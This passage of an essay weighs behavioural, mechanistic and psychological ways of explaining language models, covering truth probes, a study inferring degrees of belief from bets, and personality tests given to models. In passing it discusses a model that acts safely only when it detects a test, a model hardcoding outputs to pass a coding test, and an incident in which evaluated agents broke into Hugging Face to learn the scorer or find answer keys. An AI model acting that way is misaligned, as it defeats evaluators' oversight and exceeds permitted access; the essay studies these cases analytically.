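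Researchers typically kept testing the fish with disturbances that covered the whole body. But fish interpret these as signals from other fish, whereas prey disturbs only a small patch of the field. This became clear when researchers tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and calculated what signals reached the brain. When they applied small, local disturbances, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that had not shown up in earlier experiments. Similarly, researchers who look for a language model's "honesty circuit" using short true or false statements could miss whatever operates when a frightened user begs for reassurance.

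Krakauer and colleagues say that neural experiments are useful for testing causes, but that behavioural work provides understanding and should usually come first. The Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?* reports that neuroscientists immediately began debating this, while most psychologists probably found it obvious.

### Do internal findings settle what a model thinks?

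In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) deny that internal evidence settles whether a model believes or reasons. They think that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and knowledge, but they don't rest their case on interpretability. In their view, detecting an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing a mental state.

Cappelen and Dever argue that a speaker can follow the rules of grammar even if the process that produces her speech doesn't compute them. They imagine a person whose brain has a module that computes the rules but takes no part in ordinary speech. She usually produces sentences by shortcuts, such as recalling an old sentence and swapping a few words. At quiet moments the module checks some of these sentences and corrects the shortcuts that break the rules. Cappelen and Dever say she is following the rules, although a brain scan taken while she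 speaks would show only the shortcuts. They say the same would be true if the corrections came from outside her head, either from a linguist or from the habits of her community.

The first version of the story shows only that the scan came at the wrong moment. The second version is stronger, because no scan of her brain would find the community. It seems right about following rules, since the grammar of her language determines whether one of her sentences is a mistake. It works less well for claims about a process. Haiku can follow the rules of addition in Cappelen and Dever's sense, because training pushed it towards correct totals. But it didn't carry the 1, and no fact about its training or users could make it true that it did.

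Cappelen and Dever also hold that when a model answers a hard question correctly, we should assume it reasoned its way to the answer unless there is evidence that it didn't, such as evidence that it memorised the answer. But some of the best evidence of memorisation could come from inside the model, so internal findings can at least overturn the assumption that a model reasoned, even if they aren't needed to support it.

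They argue that internal findings aren't sufficient, using the example of a network that identifies animals in pictures. Researchers construct the image that most strongly activates one of its neurons, see a dog's snout in it and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the word "snout". Similarly, if the neurons that fired whenever you thought about Aristotle formed the shape of Argentina, this wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina.

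This is a fair complaint about labels that depend on someone's impression of a picture. Interventions provide better evidence. The feature swap that changed a date in a bibliography had the effect you would expect from the labels, which would be a strange coincidence if the labels reflected only the researchers' impressions. The swap still doesn't explain what makes a feature about a number, which requires a theory of representation.

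Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take a similar position on understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They think internal findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. Cappelen and Dever could agree with much of this, since they accept that internal data and philosophical argument together might support conclusions about thought. Cappelen and Dever's argument works against inferring beliefs directly from circuits, which few careful researchers would defend.

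### Behaviour without mental states

In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out what a speaker of an unknown language believes and means using only what the speaker says and does. The Decoder places David Chalmers's recent work in this tradition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers keeps the aim of attributing beliefs and desires but also uses a system's mechanisms as evidence. Friedman and Duede, by contrast, keep behaviour at the centre and largely set aside whether models have mental states.

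They treat a model as a participant in a conversation, so its environment is the conversation, and they suggest four ways of varying it:

- Researchers can change the weights, by training the model differently, or change its standing instructions.
- They can change the prompt, which might ask for information, try to persuade the model or challenge its safeguards. Even the order of the words may matter.
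- They can change its affordances, meaning what the model is able to do, such as search the web, run code or send an email.
- They can change the context, meaning how much of the earlier conversation the model has available and what is in it.

The behaviour to study is then the model's moves in the conversation, such as asserting something, asking a question, challenging the user, producing a picture or using a tool. Friedman and Duede want researchers to put claims about these moves to severe tests, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a model would almost certainly fail it when the claim is false.

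Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models about contested questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue, researched it or read about it. When asked again, their stated views had shifted significantly, and their choices had shifted too. This result gives someone deploying a model a reason to monitor how much it has read and debated during a conversation, even if they haven't decided whether the model believed anything about plastics.

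In a second example, Sui and colleagues found that models' answers are measurably more like stories when the models make things up. A user could therefore check more carefully any answer that reads unusually like a story, without first locating a representation of truth in the network.

Behavioural tests have real advantages. They work on commercial models whose weights are secret, and they let researchers study practical questions while philosophers argue about whether a model believes a statement or merely accepts it for present purposes. Friedman and Duede think internal methods may produce important results and don't want to abolish them, so relying on behaviour alone would be a more extreme position than theirs.

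### What behaviour leaves open

Barn owls and gerbils can both tell in the dark whether a sound came from the left or the right. According to Krakauer and colleagues, the two species do it with different circuits that carry out different algorithms. Someone who only checked whether the animals located the sound would have no reason to suspect the difference. Cappelen and Dever mention an extreme case, in which a machine with unlimited memory could produce ordinary language just by looking everything up in a table.

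In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that an artifact can sustain a conscious, intelligent mind if its input-output architecture is comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supports it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) observe that some people attribute language models' performance to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching. They trace this dispute to disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. More test scores of the same kind are unlikely to settle it. Even if Pelczar is right about what it takes to have a mind, an engineer who wants to repair a model still needs to know how that model works.

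The practical difficulty is predicting what a model will do in situations that nobody has tested. Suppose two models refuse every dangerous request during testing, one because the requests are dangerous and the other because the conversations look like tests. Their test records are identical, but only the first is safe to release. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may behave differently when they detect that someone is watching, and that a result in one setting may not hold in another. They regard the slow, piecemeal progress this implies as an advantage, because it keeps researchers from claiming more than they know. But developers release models into untested situations, so they have to extrapolate, and to do that sensibly they need some idea of what produces the behaviour.

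Severe tests help only up to a point, because a researcher can't tell whether a test is severe without knowing what else might lead a model to pass it. For example, to find out whether the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were after the answer keys or the scoring rules, someone could repeat the exercise with the answer keys in plain view and see whether the agents still went looking. This purely behavioural experiment would probably be informative, but nobody would think of running it without first considering both possible goals.

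### The behaviourist precedent

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner accepted that people have inner states, but thought they were of no use to a science of behaviour. He saw an inner state as only a link between what has happened to an animal and what it does next, so an experimenter who knows how one leads to the other can ignore the state. He added that inner states were useless for controlling behaviour unless someone could manipulate them directly, which nobody could in 1953. Researchers can now manipulate the inner states of language models directly, so one of Skinner's main reasons for ignoring inner states doesn't apply to these models.

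An experiment with rats illustrates what the behaviourists risked missing. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let some rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. These rats seemed to learn very little. When food appeared on the eleventh day, they soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the beginning. They had evidently been learning the layout all along, although their behaviour hadn't shown it. Tolman later argued that rats form a "cognitive map" of a maze.

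Tolman drew this conclusion entirely from behaviour. Friedman and Duede's four kinds of variation could also provide evidence about what goes on inside a model. A model might also have an ability that appears only when it has a reason to use it, and a researcher who chooses to ignore inner states is less likely to look for such an ability.

### Explaining a model by its training

Skinner wanted to explain behaviour by the history that produced it. This looks far more feasible for language models than for people, because a developer can keep a complete record of the text, examples and rewards used to train a model. The developer can also train two copies of a model with only one difference in their training, which no psychologist could do when studying how children are raised.

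Some of the best explanations of models draw on their training history. Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 comes from explanations of addition in its training text. Researchers can also predict some of a model's errors from the fact that it was trained to guess the next token. And if Cappelen and Dever are right, a model's training history can affect what it is doing as well as why it does it. The speaker in their story follows the rules of grammar only because something that knew the rules trained her shortcuts.

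Tinbergen distinguished how a behaviour develops from what mechanism produces it. The same distinction applies to models. Training influences a model's answers only through the weights it produces, so two models with the same weights will respond alike to the same prompts even if their histories differ. If a random process happened to generate a file identical to Claude's weights, the resulting model would behave exactly as Claude does, despite having no training history.

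A record of training doesn't explain a model's behaviour any more than a printout of its weights does, because both are enormous and someone has to work out which parts matter. In emergent misalignment, researchers know exactly which examples they added, but this doesn't tell them why the model's other traits changed. If Wilder is right that the model infers its own type, the training data explain the change only together with a hypothesis about the model's psychology. Training history would then be part of a psychology of models, just as knowing about someone's childhood can help explain her character, but it would be a poor substitute for the whole.

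### What remains of the argument

Studying circuits alone or behaviour alone is not enough, but this does not establish that language models need a separate psychology. Researchers who look inside a model need some account of what it is doing, and those who extrapolate from tests need some account of what produces the results. Neither account has to mention beliefs, desires or character.

In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. Signals from the two ears would travel along lines that delay them by different amounts, and particular cells would respond only when both signals arrived together. Over the following decades, researchers found largely this arrangement in the barn owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone could have found it by recording from neurons without a theory of the task. But that theory was at the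 cognitive level, and Jeffress didn't need to know what the owl wanted to develop it.

To justify a psychological level as well, researchers would have to find regularities that they can describe in terms of what a model wants, believes or is like, and would otherwise miss. Emergent misalignment is a promising candidate because the traits that change together have little in common as tasks. We would expect them to change together if the model had taken on a different character, but a list of the procedures it uses for each task would give us no reason to expect this. Even if the regularities are real, everyday psychological words may fit them badly, as Churchland expected for people. How well the words fit depends on how well they predict what models do.

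## Does everyday talk of beliefs and desires predict what models do?

If a friend at a party believes the last train leaves at eleven and wants to sleep at home, we expect her to leave before eleven. The prediction needs both the belief and the desire, because someone with the same belief who planned to stay in town would have no reason to hurry. People often make predictions like this about language models. Whether those predictions are justified depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers have two main accounts of that.

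### Two accounts of belief

Interpretationists think that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, assuming it is roughly rational. Dennett's intentional stance belongs to this tradition. On this account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, so beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. What happens inside the system doesn't directly matter.

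Representationalists, such as Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that believing the train leaves at eleven means having an internal state that represents this and plays the right part in producing what one does. Beliefs might explain the behaviour of an imaginary machine as well as they explain anyone's, even if it produced ordinary language by looking everything up in a table. Someone who attributes beliefs on that basis would say the machine has them, but a representationalist can say it doesn't, because none of its internal states plays the part of a belief.

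In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply both accounts to language models. They find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but the evidence that models have stable dispositions to act is much less settled.

One of their main examples of representation is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". They didn't give the model the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A powerful enough probe might have computed the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers also edited the activations to change what they took to be the contents of a square. The model's predicted moves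 changed to match the altered board. Later work suggests that the model gets from the board to a legal move partly through many special-purpose rules, which makes it look less like a player reasoning from a few principles, but it still seems to keep track of the board.

Keeping track of a board isn't enough for having beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also connects beliefs with action. Goldstein and Levinstein don't see it as much of a problem that a chatbot mostly just writes text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. Models can also now plan a piece of software, write it, test it and change the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the model wants to satisfy the user and has beliefs about the current state of the code.

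They take instability more seriously. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, and if a model says yes to one wording and no to another, no single belief explains both answers. One possible reply is that each conversation contains a separate agent, so an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent is writing. Another is that a single desire, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and some of the answers are lies. But a desire to please can explain almost any answer if we can decide afterwards what would have pleased the user. Wilder points out more generally that any behaviour is rational given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, so such an explanation is useful only if it limits what they can be.

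Goldstein and Levinstein also list features of software-writing agents that give reason to doubt they have desires. A user sets the goal, each session usually starts without any memory of the last, and training, standing instructions and the user's requests all influence the agent without a clear order of priority. The fact that a user sets the goal seems a weak reason for doubt, because an employee can want to finish a report that her manager asked for. The unclear priorities are more worrying, because we can't predict what an agent will do when its instructions conflict unless we know which of its apparent goals takes precedence.

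### The objection that models only predict text

Some critics think none of this needs investigating. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". On the strongest version of this deflationary view, asking what a model believes is a category error, because a model isn't the kind of thing that can have beliefs.

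Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants and didn't reward true beliefs for their own sake, but humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model could predict the next word of a physics textbook more accurately if it represented some physics. Someone who says a model "just" predicts text therefore needs a further argument that predicting text can't involve beliefs. Othello-GPT is a small counterexample to this general pattern of reasoning, since it was trained only to predict the next move but came to represent the board.

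This reply defeats the quick version of the objection, but it doesn't show that any model has beliefs. A critic could still argue that belief requires contact with the world. Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argued that when one islander describes a new invention, a catapult, the octopus wouldn't know what the messages were about because it has never seen anything like it. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus could represent, but they point out that it could form hypotheses about whatever produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They also note that many current models process images as well as text.

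Another, milder deflationary view is that "believes" is a figure of speech that explains nothing. This is a claim about particular models, and evidence can count against it.

### Four conditions on a belief

Economists often measure beliefs with bets. To find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, they offer her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for language models, which can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. They recommend looking inside the model for a representation of truth, which is some way the model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses that mark in generating text. They give four conditions for calling such a representation a belief, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

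- *Accuracy.* The representation should mostly be right about simple matters that the model ought to know, such as whether Paris is in France. Otherwise it couldn't help explain why the model does so well.
- *Coherence.* If the model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and harmless rewording should make no difference. The representation should also cover combinations of sentences joined by words such as "and".
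- *Uniformity.* The same representation should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the representation to produce its output. For example, if researchers pushed the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

Accuracy alone is a poor test, because researchers can only check it on sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Among those sentences, truth correlates with being easy to verify online and with being believed by most Westerners, so a probe could be detecting any of the three. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because most Westerners' beliefs are fairly coherent.

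Uniformity is unusual as a condition because it partly reflects what is convenient for researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a model might track the truth in different ways for different topics. The model would then have beliefs in a sense, but not the single representation they are looking for.

### What truth probes have found

The first probes for truth failed on negated sentences. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that accurately classified sentences as true or false from a model's activations. Their sentences included claims such as "penguins can fly" but none containing "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about chance. It stayed low even with some training on other negated sentences, so the probes were detecting something other than truth.

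Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success with larger models and simpler probes. They looked for a truth direction, a line through the space of possible activations with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. Probes trained on one topic often worked on others. Marks and Tegmark could also change whether the model called a statement true by moving its activations along the direction, which is some evidence that the model uses it. But plain and negated statements about cities had different directions. In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed that this happens because models have two directions. One tracks truth whatever the wording, and the other reverses when the sentence contains "not". Both separate true from false in the same way on plain sentences, so a probe trained only on those can't tell them apart.

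*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that whether a probe works on negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that it also depends on which layer of the model the probe reads. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers, and measured how often a probe rated a random true statement above a random false one, so a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on plain sentences about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes scored close to 0 on negated sentences, meaning they almost always rated the false statement above the true one. Perhaps these layers represent the association between Paris and France, which is also present in "Paris is not in France". By the middle layers, probes trained on plain sentences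 worked well on negated ones.

Other failures remained. One set of statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57 on these, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. The information was in the model, but it couldn't be read reliably using the direction that worked for short lists. Sums with several steps caused similar trouble. The direction also changed when the researchers put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, and for simple facts the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion weights, so larger models may do better.

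Two papers from October 2026 confirm that the results are mixed. *How High Is 0.6?* compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a predictor that uses only a statement's wording. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes were right on 97% of statements about Spanish–English translation, while the wording-only predictor was right on 49%. It is hard to see how the probes could do this without detecting something general. But probes trained only on statements that one number is larger than another did badly on statements that one number is smaller, getting 7% right for a model with 13 billion weights and 55% for one with 70 billion.

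*Social Priors* (2026) finds Bürger's general truth direction once, in Qwen3-32B, and uses it unchanged as a measuring instrument on 15 models in the study. In the typical model, it ranked a true statement above a false one 96% of the time. But with a cut-off so strict that only 1% of false statements passed as true, it recognised only about half of the true ones. It is good enough for comparing groups of statements, but it would be a poor lie detector for a single important claim.

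These results meet the accuracy condition for simple facts, and the problem with "not" looks mostly solved. Uniformity is now the weakest point, because a probe that works on facts about cities can fail on a short count of the same cities.

### Belief, acceptance and a log of thoughts

Friedman and Duede worry that even a representation that met all four conditions might be an acceptance instead of a belief. They take the idea of acceptance from the philosopher Michael Bratman (1992). Suppose a hiker thinks a mushroom is probably edible but treats it as poisonous because a mistake could kill her. She accepts that it is poisonous without believing it. Acceptances guide what people do, can concern any subject, and have to fit together to some extent, so they could pass much the same tests as beliefs.

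We can tell belief from acceptance by changing what is at stake. If someone offered the hiker a small bet on the mushroom's species, she would bet that it was edible. Her acceptance depended on the danger, whereas a belief should depend on the evidence, not the stakes. A probe trained on isolated sentences labelled true or false doesn't test for this difference. Friedman and Duede say that designing data to test for it is a research task in its own right. It looks possible, though. Researchers could place the same claim in conversations with the same evidence but different stakes, and see whether the probe's output changed.

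Chalmers has a much more ambitious aim, which he calls propositional interpretability. It means explaining a system by its propositional attitudes, the states such as believing or wanting that something be so. He sets the challenge of building a "thought logging" system that would take in the facts about a model's algorithm, and perhaps about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the model's attitudes. For a model that cheats on a coding test, the log might include a desire that the tests pass, a belief that the tests check only three inputs, and an intention to write code that returns the three expected outputs. He also suggests recording the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude where possible, which would connect the psychological level to the neural one.

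Nobody has a thought logger for people, except a piecemeal one that relies mostly on behaviour. A truth probe would be one small part of a thought logger for models. Someone has to choose each sentence to test, so a probe can't reveal a belief nobody thought to ask about. It also gives no information about what the model wants.

Desires have been studied less than beliefs. Friedman and Duede discuss a list of typical features of desire that Cappelen and Dever use: someone who wants a thing acts to get it, is pleased when she seems to be getting it, thinks it good and notices information that bears on it. A system doesn't need all of these features to count as wanting something, as long as it has enough of them. Researchers could test for some of them through behaviour, for example by checking whether a model picks out the relevant facts from a long document without being asked to, but it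 is much less clear how they would test for pleasure.

### Predicting decisions from a degree of belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) study a model's beliefs only through its behavior. They test whether a single number, representing how strongly the model believes a claim, predicts its answers to new questions about that claim. They write the payoffs into the question instead of using real money, and ask the model what to do.

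A bet can reveal a degree of belief because the points at stake determine how likely a claim must be for the bet to be worth taking. Suppose a bet wins 3 points if a claim is true and loses 5 if it is false. For someone who believes the claim to degree *p*, the expected gain is 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 5, which is positive only if *p* is greater than 5/8, or 62.5%. So a model that gives the claim a 70% chance should accept the bet, and one that gives it 60% should decline. A model that states a probability of 60% and accepts anyway may still have a belief. It might like risk, or it might be careless in turning its belief into a number. But over many such bets, we would expect it to accept more often as its belief gets stronger.

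The study covered nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They did three tasks, with 500 cases in each:

- judging from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease
- judging from the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, whether a particular player was one
- judging from a description of a social science experiment which of two groups would have the higher average result

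Each model answered 16 separate questions about every case. Three asked how likely the claim was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decisions came in sets of three that should have the same answer. In one set, for example, the model was told to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least a third, offered a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1, and told that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. In all three, the model should act if it believes the chance of disease is more than a third.

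Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. When a model stated a probability, they expected it to fall somewhere near *z*. For each yes-or-no decision they used the formula

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The number β has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, and a large β means that the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes". The model is equally likely to say either when the log-odds of *z* equals −α/β, which gives the cut-off that it is really using. For a model that handled the bet above perfectly, the cut-off would be 5/8.

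They estimated α and β for each question from one group of cases. For each new case, they calculated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For instance, they might predict a model's 13 decisions about a patient from its three statements about how likely the patient was to be ill. The restrictions on the formula force *z* to behave as a degree of belief should. Without them, a single number could encode any pattern of answers.

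The method worked well for the strongest models. Its predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. It worked much less well for weaker models, and scores broadly rose with general ability. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the tasks and two ways of posing the decision, then used it to predict answers in the third task, with the decision posed the third way. They took the cut-off from the instructions. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but became considerably worse for the weaker ones. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because a formula that had only captured a model's habits in questions about kidney patients would be little use for predicting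 its answers in a game of Werewolf.

For the best models, asking directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The strongest models also came closest to using the cut-offs in their instructions. Weaker ones often needed to be more confident to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another way. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief but don't reliably convert them into probabilities. That may be right for models in the middle of the range, but there is less reason to believe it of a model whose answers the method predicts badly.

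They also checked whether a model's belief about a case was fixed before it started reasoning. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The same model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same evidence in two conversations.

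The study helps address Friedman and Duede's worry about acceptance. The payoffs varied while the evidence about each patient or player stayed the same, and one number still predicted the answers. We would expect this of a belief, although the stakes were only imaginary points. A model that treated a patient as ill whenever a mistake would carry a large penalty, and as healthy otherwise, could still fit the pattern if it based all its decisions on one estimate of the risk. In that case, the estimate would be its belief.

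Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they show belief. A simple medical calculator that estimates a patient's risk and compares it with a cut-off would pass the kidney test perfectly. It couldn't play Werewolf, so success across a range of tasks is some evidence of belief, but most people would want more before saying that a system believes things. An interpretationist might be satisfied with these results, but a representationalist would want to know what in the network corresponds to *z*.

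The method also covers only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. The researchers largely supply the desires by putting the payoffs in the instructions, so the study is much better evidence for beliefs than for desires.

### The motive for the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators of a real incident have to infer what the agents wanted. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. This explanation combines a desire to do well in the test, or at least to avoid a penalty, with a belief that Hugging Face held clues to the scoring. But an agent that wanted the answer keys and believed that Hugging Face held them could have broken in just as readily, so we can't tell from the break-in alone which explanation is right.

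The agents' posts on their message board are more specific evidence, but they need careful handling because models can be wrong about their own reasons, as Claude was when it claimed to have carried the 1. The posts have an advantage over answers to an interviewer because other agents may act on them. If one agent proposed looking for the scoring rules and others then searched for files about scoring, the post would help predict what the group did, even if it misdescribed the first agent's internal state. What agents opened, copied or ignored once inside would be even better evidence.

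The distinction between belief and acceptance could matter here too. On one account, the agents had convinced themselves that a human grader would punish cheats. They may have believed this, or they may have acted as if it were true because the penalty for being caught would have been severe. If they believed it, good evidence that no human would read their work should have changed what they did, whereas a smaller penalty might have been enough to change it if they only accepted it.

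## Do psychological tests made for humans measure anything in models?

Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief, which they couldn't observe directly, from its answers. Personality tests work in much the same way, and many researchers have given them to language models. Research on language models often draws on psychology. *The Incomplete Bridge* covers 3,962 papers on language models from seven leading AI venues between 2023 and 2025, and about a quarter of them cite at least one work of psychology.

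Psychologists developed these tests for people and checked them on people. A model will answer almost any questionnaire, and a researcher can always average the answers, so a score doesn't show that the test measured anything in the model.

### How a personality test works

A personality questionnaire consists of short statements, called items, such as "On most days, I feel cheerful and optimistic". People rate each one, typically from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Psychologists can't observe a trait like extraversion directly, so they treat it as a latent construct, a hidden property that leads people to answer related items in related ways. The best-known set of such constructs is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

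A test is reliable if it measures something precisely, even if that isn't what it was meant to measure. One common check is whether people who score high on one item also score high on the others in the same group. A tape measure measures head size very reliably but would still make a poor intelligence test, so a test also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures the construct it claims to measure. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) point out in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* that this requires the construct to exist and changes in it to cause changes in the answers.

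Comparing two populations requires measurement invariance as well. A simple model of how someone answers an item is

answer = τ + λ × trait + error

where τ is the answer we would expect from someone whose trait score is zero, and λ is how much the answer changes as the trait increases. The item is invariant if τ and λ are the same in both populations. Consider the statement "I would feel afraid if I had to travel in bad weather conditions", which counts towards emotionality. A chatbot might disagree because it never travels, and its low score would then have nothing to do with how emotional it is. According to *Position* (2025), which argues for AI-specific tests, a lack of invariance between people and models means that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have one at all.

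### A model that agrees with everything

Some people tend to agree with survey items regardless of their content, which is called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that its effect in human surveys is around 10%. To guard against it, psychologists word some items in the opposite direction. A test of extraversion might include both "I am talkative" and "I am usually quiet". On a scale from 1 to 5, they score a reversed item by subtracting the answer from 6, so strong agreement with "I am usually quiet" counts as 1.

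Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a five-point extraversion test with five normal items and five reversed ones. It scores 4 on the normal items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3, the middle of the scale. It looks like a moderately extraverted respondent, but it has claimed to be both talkative and quiet. The same answers would score 3.4 if seven of the ten items were normal, and 4 if all ten were. The score reflects only the mix of items, because the model gives every item the same answer.

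The gap between the two kinds of item, 4 − 2 = 2 in this example, measures agree bias. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), the average bias was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 had a larger bias than 89% of the people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

These are old models, but a much larger study found the same kind of problem. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a battery of personality and risk-preference tests. People who agree with the normal items on a scale tend to disagree with the reversed ones, so before any scores are flipped, the two should have a strong negative correlation. *GYROval* (2026) reports the study's correlations as −0.69 to −0.82 for people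 and +0.61 to +0.81 for models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labelled option, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. A ranking of models by neuroticism would therefore mostly reflect which end of the scale each one tends to choose.

Models don't always prefer to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a study by Braun in which models leaned towards "No" on yes-or-no questions in English. It also describes one by Tjuatja and colleagues in which nine models mostly didn't share people's response biases. Researchers therefore have to measure each model's bias in the format they are using, rather than borrow a standard correction from human surveys.

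### Do human traits appear in the answers?

Psychologists often check a questionnaire by factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If people who make the first move in social situations also make friends quickly in a new place, a shared cause such as extraversion could plausibly explain both. Peereboom and colleagues used this method to compare 365 people in the UK with three OpenAI models, one version of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4, which each answered about 400 times. The people and the models all took a 60-item test of six traits and a 42-item test of "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty.

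The people's answers formed seven groups instead of six, but most items were still grouped with the ones they belong with in theory. The models' answers mostly formed groups that made no sense. For GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4, one group consisted almost entirely of reversed items from different traits, probably because these models responded more to the direction of the wording than to its meaning. On the dark traits, neither model's answers had enough in common for factor analysis. The newer GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to some items, so the researchers couldn't analyse any of its answers.

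GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty and on rage at not getting what it is owed, which someone who looked only at the averages might take for a safety problem. But its scores on the dark traits rose with its score for honesty and humility, with correlations of about 0.4, whereas in people they fall, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.57. The older GPT-4's correlations were negative, though mostly weaker than people's, so a researcher might have declared the test valid for GPT-4 without noticing that the test's items didn't form sensible groups.

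The study treats each model as a population and each set of answers as a person. But running one model 400 times could be more like asking one person the same questions 400 times. The answers would then differ mainly because the model picks its words partly at random, and there is no reason to expect this randomness to make the answers vary in the ways people do. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that honesty should still go with less sadism within a single individual. This seems optimistic, since one respondent's random slips needn't show any particular pattern. Meyer and colleagues' study is less exposed to the objection because it compares 56 different models.

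*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that factor analysis is a poor way to judge models because human data often fail the same checks, particularly when researchers compare populations. Peereboom and colleagues' human sample fitted the six-trait theory only moderately well. *GYROval* describes a similar dispute among researchers who compare values across cultures. Some think strict invariance is too much to ask, and others reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. It is reasonable not to treat every imperfect fit as proof that a trait is missing, but a more lenient standard wouldn't validate a test on which the models that agree most with a statement also agree most with its opposite.

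### Does a score predict what a model does?

A trait score should also predict something other than answers to questionnaires. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire and a test of self-regulation to 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked every question 27 times, three times for each combination of three sets of standing instructions and three levels of randomness.

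The profiles looked respectable at first. The researchers compared six of the smaller models with versions that had only been through pretraining, and found that post-training made the answers more stable. Self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, much as it does in people. The researchers then gave the models tasks that psychologists have linked to these traits:

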